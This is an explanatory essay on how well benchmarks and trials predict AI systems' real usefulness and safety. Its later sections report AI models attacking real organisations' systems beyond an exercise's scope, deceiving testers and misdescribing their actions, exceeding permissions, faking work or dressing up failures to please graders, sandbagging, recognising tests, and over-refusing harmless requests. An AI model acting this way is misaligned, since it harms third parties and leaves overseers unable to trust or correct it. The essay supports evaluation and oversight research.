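METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones together worked on more than 800 tasks. The table gives the results METR (2026) reported. A minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI.

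| Developers | Start of trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 16 | February 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original 16 | August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both estimates from the second trial suggest a saving, but both intervals include zero. METR also considers the estimates unreliable. Many developers did not want to do half of their work without AI, and some refused to take part for that reason. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks that they were unwilling to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another didn't finish any of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so people gave up less money by refusing. Developers who did other work while an agent was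 running also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

Most of these problems remove the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time, much as Eddington's fishing net missed the small fish, so the true saving is probably larger than the estimates in the table. METR thinks that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. The refusals are some evidence that the tools had become useful, but the developers in the first trial also thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

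### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Maintainers of open-source projects read proposed changes and decide whether to merge them into the official version. SWE-bench and similar benchmarks only run automated tests on the changes. METR compared the two standards in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. METR adjusted this figure because the maintainers also rejected some human-written changes that their projects had actually accepted.

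This comparison isolates the effect of the scoring rule, because the maintainers and the automated tests judged the same code and the agents had no human user. But the agents had no chance to revise their work, whereas a human developer whose change is rejected will usually read the maintainer's comments and try again. The result therefore doesn't show how often the agents could have satisfied a maintainer after revising.

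*Anthropic ships Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a newsletter from June 2026, relays a similar finding from FrontierCode that over half of SWE-bench solutions fail a real code review. FrontierCode, a benchmark by the company Cognition, grades changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5 scores 29.3% and GPT-5.5 scores 5.7% on the hardest part of its first version, according to Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained*. On SWE-bench Pro, which relies on automated tests, the two models score 80.3% and 58.6%, according to LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. The stricter grading and the harder tasks must each account for some of this difference, but the published scores don't separate their effects.

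Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. The following month, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1%, the best result in its comparison. The difference between 29.3% and 49.1% doesn't measure progress, because the two versions of FrontierCode are different tests. FrontierCode's grades also stand in for maintainers' decisions on real projects, so its predictive validity depends on how often the grades match those decisions.

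### Medical advice

In medicine, the human user mattered most. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain. Doctors wrote ten descriptions of someone with a medical problem. Each participant read a description, then said what might be wrong and what the person should do, such as wait or call an ambulance. Some participants could consult one of the 2024 models GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

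| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, with the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people with a model did no better than the control group. The models and the people answered the same questions about the same cases, so different tasks cannot explain the gap between them. Part of the gap arose because people often left out important details when they described the problem. A model mentioned a relevant condition in only about two thirds of the conversations. Even then, many people did not include that condition in their answer, which added to the gap.

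The trial also included a cheaper test in which other language models played the participants. These simulated users did better than the real ones, so a developer who relied on them would have missed much of the problem.

Newer models have more medical knowledge, but that can do little to close this gap, because the 2024 models could already name a relevant condition 95% of the time. To help these users, a model would have to prompt them for the missing details and make its main conclusion hard to overlook. A test that supplies the full description cannot measure either skill.

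The results can be better when the user is a professional and does not have to ask for help. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues studied a tool built on GPT-4o at 15 clinics in Nairobi. It read clinicians' notes as they worked and warned them of possible mistakes. The study covered 39,849 visits, and independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI helped run the study and has a commercial interest in the result. GPT-4o was also one of the models that had failed to help the British participants, so a model's usefulness can depend heavily on the setting.

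### Laboratory biology

By 2025, language models were doing very well on written biology questions. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. Some people worried that such a model could help a beginner make a dangerous virus.

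In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested how much mid-2025 AI models help beginners in a real laboratory. All 153 participants had access to the internet, and half also had access to AI models. They attempted five tasks, such as growing cells, which together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic material. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the other group (6.6%) completed the core set of tasks.

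The trial differs from the question set in several ways. Answering a question about cell culture requires knowledge, while growing cells also requires steady hands and the ability to notice that something has gone wrong. The novices also had to know what to ask. AI developers have released several generations of models since the summer of 2025, so the result is weak evidence of what a novice could do with today's models.

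### What can a null result rule out?

The trial does not show that the virology scores had no bearing on laboratory work. If AI doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would find a significant difference only about one time in four. The observed result also favors no difference over a doubling only weakly. When each hypothesis is given the underlying completion rate that fits the result best, the result is about 2.6 times as probable if AI makes no difference as it is if AI doubles the rate.

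Other results from the same trial hint at a benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, including the cell culture task, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the other group. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have somewhat lowered the novices' chances of success or more than doubled them. The trial is strong evidence against a tenfold increase.

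METR's second trial has the same limitation. Even if its data had no selection effects, the estimate for the new developers would be only about 1.3 times as probable if AI saved no time as it would be if AI saved 10%.

The medical trial also found no benefit, but it is much more informative because it was large and the model had done so well on its own. If users had been able to use most of the medical information the model could provide, nearly all of them would have named a relevant condition, and a trial with 1,298 people would certainly have detected that.

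Even a precise null result refutes a benchmark only if the benchmark score implied a benefit. Inferring "this model helps novices in the laboratory" from "this model answers virology questions well" requires assuming that a lack of knowledge holds novices back, that they ask the right questions and that they can carry out the advice. If a large trial found no effect, one of those assumptions might be false, and the score might still accurately measure the model's knowledge of virology. The result would count against using the score to forecast what novices can do.

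### Paid work

OpenAI built the GDPval benchmark in September 2025 to measure performance on real jobs. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks from 44 occupations, and experts compared the results from models and humans without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 nearly matched the humans. The models did best when the prompt contained everything they needed, and less well in occupations that require people to work out what a client wants.

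The Remote Labor Index, released soon afterwards, gave a very different impression. It consists of 240 paid projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether a paying client would accept the AI's work and whether it is at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that when the index launched, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects.

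Both tests compare AI with professionals and neither involves a human user, so most of the gap between their results must come from the tasks. A freelance architect must produce a working 3D model with specialised software, which is difficult for AI agents, while many GDPval tasks require a document or a spreadsheet.

The models have since improved a good deal. Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the freelance projects, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The Center for AI Safety also gave these three models better tools than earlier ones had, so not all of the gain comes from the models themselves. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports 16.1% for Fable 5, based on the 218 projects that evaluators could judge before the US government restricted access to the model.

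Some newer tests require models to search for information as an employee would. GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, includes a mock company takeover with about 2,000 files. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the best model scored 12% overall and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. In a few other fields, safety filters blocked some models' answers, which lowered their scores for reasons unrelated to skill.

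Low scores can also come from a strict scoring rule. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, where Fable 5 satisfied more of the grading criteria than any other model but satisfied all of them on only 3% of tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each task has 20 criteria and that a model meets each one independently with probability 0.85. It will then complete about 4% of tasks perfectly (0.85²⁰). If the probability rises to 0.95, it will complete about 36% perfectly. The first model could be described as 85% competent or 4% competent. The 4% figure is more relevant if a single mistake makes the work worthless, while 85% is closer to the truth if a colleague can fix the mistakes in a few minutes.

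The research group Epoch AI tried to avoid artificial tasks altogether by testing models on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and planning research. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get and had one attempt, without human help. Kelly Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

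Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A human reviewer who knew the subject might catch this error, but checking takes time, and a draft that meets 65% of the criteria may not save any time overall.

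Epoch repeated the exercise in November with Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities. Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither they nor the other four models met the standard for an employee. These models are very recent, so later progress in AI can't explain the gap between their scores and their performance at work. But Epoch had earlier dropped a simple chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If testers remove each task that AI learns to do, models will keep failing the remaining ones even while they take over more of the job.

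### Do the scores at least rank systems correctly?

A test can be badly wrong about how good each system is and still rank the systems correctly, as ImageNet mostly did for image classifiers. The Center for AI Safety saw this when it tried replacing human evaluators with AI judges. The AI judges ranked the newer models correctly but scored Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high and GPT-5.5 almost three times too high. That implies scores of roughly 21% and 18%, compared with 8.3% and 6.3% from human evaluators. Judging a 3D model properly requires opening it in the right software and inspecting it, which AI judges do badly for the same reason that AI workers do. GPT-5.5 had once used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building whose 3D model was flawed.

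Someone could have used the AI judges' scores to choose between the two models, but the scores would have badly misled anyone deciding whether to replace a freelancer. Even the choice between models would have been uncertain, because with 240 projects, 8.3% is 20 successes and 6.3% is 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Rankings can be right about the order and still conceal how far apart two systems are. LeoDex reports that Fable 5 scored 161 on Epoch's capabilities index, only two points more than GPT-5.5 Pro. Yet Fable 5 completed two and a half times as many freelance projects as GPT-5.5, and on the hardest FrontierCode tasks its score was five times as high. (The Pro version may be somewhat better than the one in those two tests.)

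Benchmarks also sometimes rank systems in the wrong order. Gemini 3 Pro led many benchmarks when Google released it in November 2025, but it completed 1.25% of the freelance projects (3 out of 240), fewer than some much older systems. On Epoch's work, the leading closed models did better than the open-weight ones, as their index scores would suggest. But among the leaders, Fable 5.1 roughly tied with GPT-6 Astra despite scoring three points lower on the index. Range restriction would explain this, although 11 tasks are also too few to reveal a small difference.

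A model's rank can also depend on how the testers treat refusals. Fable 5's safety filters block some scientific questions. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* (2026), when the testing company Vals AI passed these questions to Opus 4.8, Fable 5 scored 93% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and ranked second. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5's score fell to 56% and it ranked 94th. Both scores are accurate, but the 93% describes what a scientist would get from a service that switches models automatically, and the 56% describes what they would get from Fable 5 alone.

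Other faults hardly affect a benchmark score. According to OpenAI's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). But Zvi Mowshowitz says in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that user feedback has been mostly negative. In his view, the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and it is very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly. People who post their opinions of a new model are not a random sample, so this is weak evidence about the typical user. It still deserves attention because a test with complete instructions and an AI grader would probably miss both faults.

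Under30CEO advises companies to collect five real tasks, give each AI product the same messy files that a new employee would get, and judge the results by their own standards. This addresses most causes of a gap between test scores and performance in use, because the tasks, users and scoring rule are the company's own. But five tasks are too few. If one model would succeed at 80% of a company's tasks and another at 60%, the worse model will do at least as well as the better one on five tasks about 36% of the time. With 50 tasks, that falls to about 2%.

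## Does passing a safety test show that an AI system is safe?

A company that tries an AI product on 50 tasks will soon notice if the product often does poor work. Safety testers look for rarer and more serious failures, such as a model deceiving its operators or attacking someone's computers. By Mayo's severity requirement, finding no such failures is evidence of safety only if an unsafe system would probably have failed the test.

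Some safety tests, called *capability tests*, check whether a model can do something dangerous. A poor performance is reassuring in these tests, as in the trial where AI gave biology novices little measurable help. *Alignment tests* check whether a model acts as its developers and users intend when it has a chance to do otherwise.

Either kind of test can measure the wrong thing. If testers count refusals, a model that refuses every question about suicide gets a perfect score, although it would fail people who need help. Anthropic gave this example in a post on designing safety tests, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Anthropic advised developers to also check how often a model refuses harmless requests, and to test long conversations, because a model that handles the first message well may go wrong by the fifth.

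### How much can a clean record rule out?

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each use and that the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, one sets this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials with no failures, the claim that the failure rate is below 1% has a severity of 0.95.

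| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The limit is an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A system with 300 clean trials may never fail, but the trials alone can't distinguish it from one that will fail 10,000 times in a million uses. Whether that is acceptable depends on the kind of failure, since 10,000 deleted databases would be far worse than 10,000 rude answers.

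The calculation also assumes that each trial adds new information. If testers write ten scenarios and reword each one 30 times, and the wording makes no difference, they have in effect run only ten trials, and the upper limit is 26%.

More seriously, the limit applies only to uses that resemble the test. Suppose a model always fails in a situation that arises once in 10,000 uses. A random sample of 300 uses would miss that situation 97% of the time, yet the model would fail about 100 times in a million uses. A tester who suspected the situation could reveal the flaw with a single trial, so testers usually search for dangerous situations instead of sampling ordinary ones.

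Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, did this with 904 scenarios that put models under pressure, for example by giving them conflicting instructions or having a user claim false authority. The 24 models they tested passed between 43% and 90% of the scenarios. Most users don't try to trick a model, so the best model's score doesn't mean that it misbehaves in one conversation out of ten. But ordinary use also includes situations that nobody thought of testing, so even a perfect score wouldn't have shown that the model was safe there.

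Another approach is to imitate a particular use closely. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) simulates safety research inside an AI company, has models help with it, and checks whether they sabotage the work. A clean result is little evidence about how a customer service chatbot will behave, but it is more relevant to the company's own researchers than a general score would be.

### Models that recognise a test

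Even when a test closely imitates real use, a model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. In tests described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an evaluation.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a narrower measure that Anthropic uses. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of the company's behavioural audits. A judge then scored whether the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The judge found good evidence of this in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% is compatible with the 96%, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without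 acting on that possibility.

An AI system does nothing wrong by recognising a safety test, but passing is then weaker evidence of how it usually behaves. Careful drivers know when they are taking a driving test, so a driver's knowing this is no evidence that he speeds on other days. But the examiner would learn more about how he usually drives by following him home unnoticed.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safe model always passes a test and that an unsafe model fails it 80% of the time unless it recognises the test. A pass is then five times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. If half of all unsafe models behave well because they recognise the test, an unsafe model will pass 60% of the time, and that likelihood ratio falls from 5 to about 1.7. If every unsafe model did this, a pass would be no evidence of safety. A failure would still be strong evidence of a problem,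 because safe models never fail in this example.

The size of the loss therefore depends on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, and there is no loss if the behaviour stays the same. cheema complains that Anthropic has estimated neither the size nor the direction of this effect. The direction is not obvious, because a model may behave better if it expects someone to grade it, or worse if it thinks that nobody real can get hurt.

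Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that this weakness in the evidence will be harder to detect in more capable models. A developer using last year's detection methods may therefore find fewer signs that a new model recognizes tests, even if it recognizes them more often.

### Planting flaws to see whether a test finds them

Researchers can check a safety test with a *positive control*, a model that they know has the flaw the test is supposed to detect. Running the test on this model lets them estimate how often the test would detect the flaw if it were there.

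In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to give whatever answers would score highly with the systems that grade it, even if people would dislike those answers. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it. The fourth could only converse with the model, while the others could also examine its internal workings and training data.

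If we treat the four teams as a random sample, their three successes are compatible with a detection rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. All four teams also studied the same flaw, so we can infer little about how often auditors would find a different one. The result is better evidence that auditors need access to more than a model's answers.

In 2025, AISI ran an auditing game to evaluate ten methods of detecting *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. The auditors could not reliably distinguish ordinary models from those their colleagues had trained to underperform. The game included ordinary models as negative controls, like the dead salmon in the fMRI study, because auditors could otherwise have found every planted flaw by accusing every model.

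Suppose an audit finds three quarters of planted flaws and never raises a false alarm. If it finds natural flaws at the same rate, a clean audit favours the claim that the model has no natural flaw by four to one. If it finds them at half that rate, the ratio is only 1.6 to one.

Natural flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. Researchers can plant only flaws they have thought of, and training a model on a narrow set of examples may leave traces that a flaw picked up gradually would not. The auditors also know they are taking part in an exercise, so they may search harder than usual. The kinds of interpretability tools that had worked on planted quirks did not help in Karvonen and colleagues' tests on ordinary models, although those tests did not involve looking for a hidden objective.

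Researchers can avoid the problem by using real flaws as controls. AISI built an automated monitor to detect models cheating in its tests, then tried it on cheating that people had found by hand. This gives an estimate of how many cases it misses. The estimate may still be too low, since the cases people overlooked are probably also harder for the monitor to detect. AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

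### When Claude broke into real systems

In 2026 a series of accidents showed how a safety record can look clean because nobody has examined it. Anthropic ran cybersecurity exercises in which Claude models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected some of them, and they broke into the systems of real organisations.

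Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, report that some of the break-ins happened in April but that Anthropic didn't discover them until late July, when it audited its tests after a similar incident at OpenAI. Until then, the company's record would have looked clean whether or not its models had attacked anyone.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and these contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million of them. This larger search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

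The larger scan found all four known incidents, which served as positive controls. That is reassuring, but four successes out of four are compatible with a detection rate as low as 47%. All four incidents also occurred in exercises built by the same outside company, so they are a poor guide to whether the scan would detect other kinds of incident.

In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model had no opportunity to attack a real system, so the four incidents among them don't show how often it would attack one if it could. In a separate AISI exercise, the testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise, affecting real people and organisations, in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a plausible range from about 11% to 35%). At that rate,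 ten runs with internet access would have had about a 90% chance of revealing the problem, whereas any number of runs without it could have missed the problem.

Anthropic at first played down what the incidents implied about its models, telling Congress in a letter that they were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company later retreated from this claim, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that it could have handled the matter better. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they went on to attack them.

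By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had already described both problems in its system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, so its tests had found the relevant tendencies. This is some evidence of the tests' predictive validity, but the findings did not lead Anthropic to prevent the harm.

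One defence of the models is that they thought everything was part of the exercise. This is fairly convincing for the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model accidentally made its task impossible and attacked a stranger's machine only after trying and failing eight times to end the exercise. It considered that the machine might belong to an outsider in just 1% of its reasoning blocks. Anthropic was less worried by this incident than by the others.

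The defence is weaker for Mythos 5. AISI researchers recreated their exercise in a simulation, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies and recommend that testers count harmful behaviour as important evidence even if a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

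Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The models may have had better training, or they may have been more aware that they were being tested. Either explanation would account for better behaviour in the exercise, so the improvement alone doesn't show which is right. To find out, testers would have to vary how much the exercise looks like a test and see whether the improvement remains.

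### A model that failed

Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the model in October. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It also tended to do more than it had permission to do, without checking first.

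OpenAI held the model back despite having a commercial reason to release it. This shows that a bad result could change what OpenAI did, as the counterfactual check requires, so passing the same tests is more than a formality.

However, one failure doesn't show how many unsafe models would pass. Tests that run for a few weeks can easily catch a model that often exceeds its instructions but miss one that does something much worse in one conversation out of a million.

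A pass also becomes weaker evidence if a developer keeps revising a rejected model until it passes. Suppose the revisions fix nothing and each version has a 20% chance of passing by luck. Across five versions, the chance that at least one passes is 67%. The same problem arises when researchers keep testing a useless drug until they get a significant result. Revisions may remove the flaw, though, and a developer can check whether they did by reserving some tests for the final version.

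### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

A developer that has run many tests still has to decide what they show together, and that overall judgment can get worse over time. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in its models as low. According to the Japanese site ITmedia, this was one level riskier than the "very low" rating in its February report, partly because of how Mythos 5 had behaved in tests.

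METR examined the argument in October, in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

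METR thus thought the conclusion was probable but poorly tested, as in the merchant's case when 98 of every 100 sacks of wheat were resistant and he watered every tray. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had similarly found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low.

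An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited doesn't depend on the model's good intentions. If a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan, it is safe in that respect even if it recognises every alignment test. But the argument holds only if the capability tests brought out the model's full ability, and it applies only to the models tested. Each more capable successor needs a new assessment, and at some point models will be too capable for the argument to work.

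### Do imperfect tests add up?

One defence of current practice is that no single test has to be conclusive. Suppose a safe model always passes, and an unsafe one has a 50% chance of passing each test. One pass then favours safety by only two to one, but if the tests are independent, ten passes favour it by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to one.

The tests may share a weakness, though. Suppose one unsafe model in ten would recognise all ten tests and behave well on them. An unsafe model then has a probability of about 0.101 of passing them all, and the ratio is just under 10. Adding more tests of the same kind could never raise it above 10.

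Petrova and Burden found that models that did well on one kind of behaviour, such as honesty, tended to do well on most others, with self-preservation as the main exception. This is some reason to expect a model that passes tests of many behaviours to do well on an untested one too. But the same AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored every scenario, so its scoring habits may explain part of the pattern. Its scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those of human raters in a sample of 50 scenarios, which limits how much those habits can explain. It agreed with the raters much less about which specific faults a model had shown.

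Adding tests helps most when they are likely to go wrong in different ways. This is partly why Mayo's three scales were convincing, and the books she weighed on them were a positive control. A developer could combine alignment tests with capability tests, audits that have found planted flaws, and a search of records from real use. An unsafe model might pass any one of these by luck, but to pass them all it would have to be lucky in a different way each time.

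### Should developers have to state their assumptions?

It is hard to tell whether two tests share a weakness unless the developer says what each one takes for granted. Peter Barnett (not the Matthew Barnett who argued with MIRI about GPT-4) and Lisa Thiergart, both of MIRI, would make this compulsory. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, discuss tests in which a model attempts a *proxy task*, a safer or simpler stand-in for something dangerous. If the model can't do the proxy task, the developer concludes that it can't do the dangerous one. They argue that this conclusion needs three assumptions:

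- The developer has considered every way in which the model could cause serious harm.
- Nothing that fails the proxy task could succeed at the dangerous task by another route.
- The testers got the model to perform as well as it can.

To predict the abilities of future models, developers often watch for a milder ability that they expect to appear before a dangerous one. They also have to assume that the milder ability will come first, and far enough ahead for them to notice it and stop.

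Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the assumptions about today's models for human misuse, because experts can work out what a criminal might try. They see no way at present to justify these assumptions for a model acting on its own, because it might find a method no human has considered. They propose that regulators require developers to publish and defend their assumptions, have outside experts review them, and halt development if the defence is inadequate.

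Publishing the assumptions would take little work compared with running the tests, and it would let outsiders challenge the weakest one. The proposal to halt development is more controversial. If three independent assumptions each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all three hold is 73%, far below the very high probability that Barnett and Thiergart want for high-risk systems. They believe nobody can yet justify some of these assumptions, so their rule would stop much of the work on advanced AI.

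A critic can reply that a false assumption only removes the support the test gave and doesn't make the model dangerous. The probability of danger then returns to what it was before the test, so people will want to carry on only if they already thought catastrophe very unlikely. The disagreement about halting is therefore mostly about that earlier probability, and about who should have to prove their case when the possible harm is very large.

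The case for writing down assumptions is much easier to accept. Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises relied on the assumption that the models had no internet connection, which an engineer could have checked in advance. Ryan reports that Anthropic has since paused many of the tests that give models internet access and now monitors web-search tests in real time.
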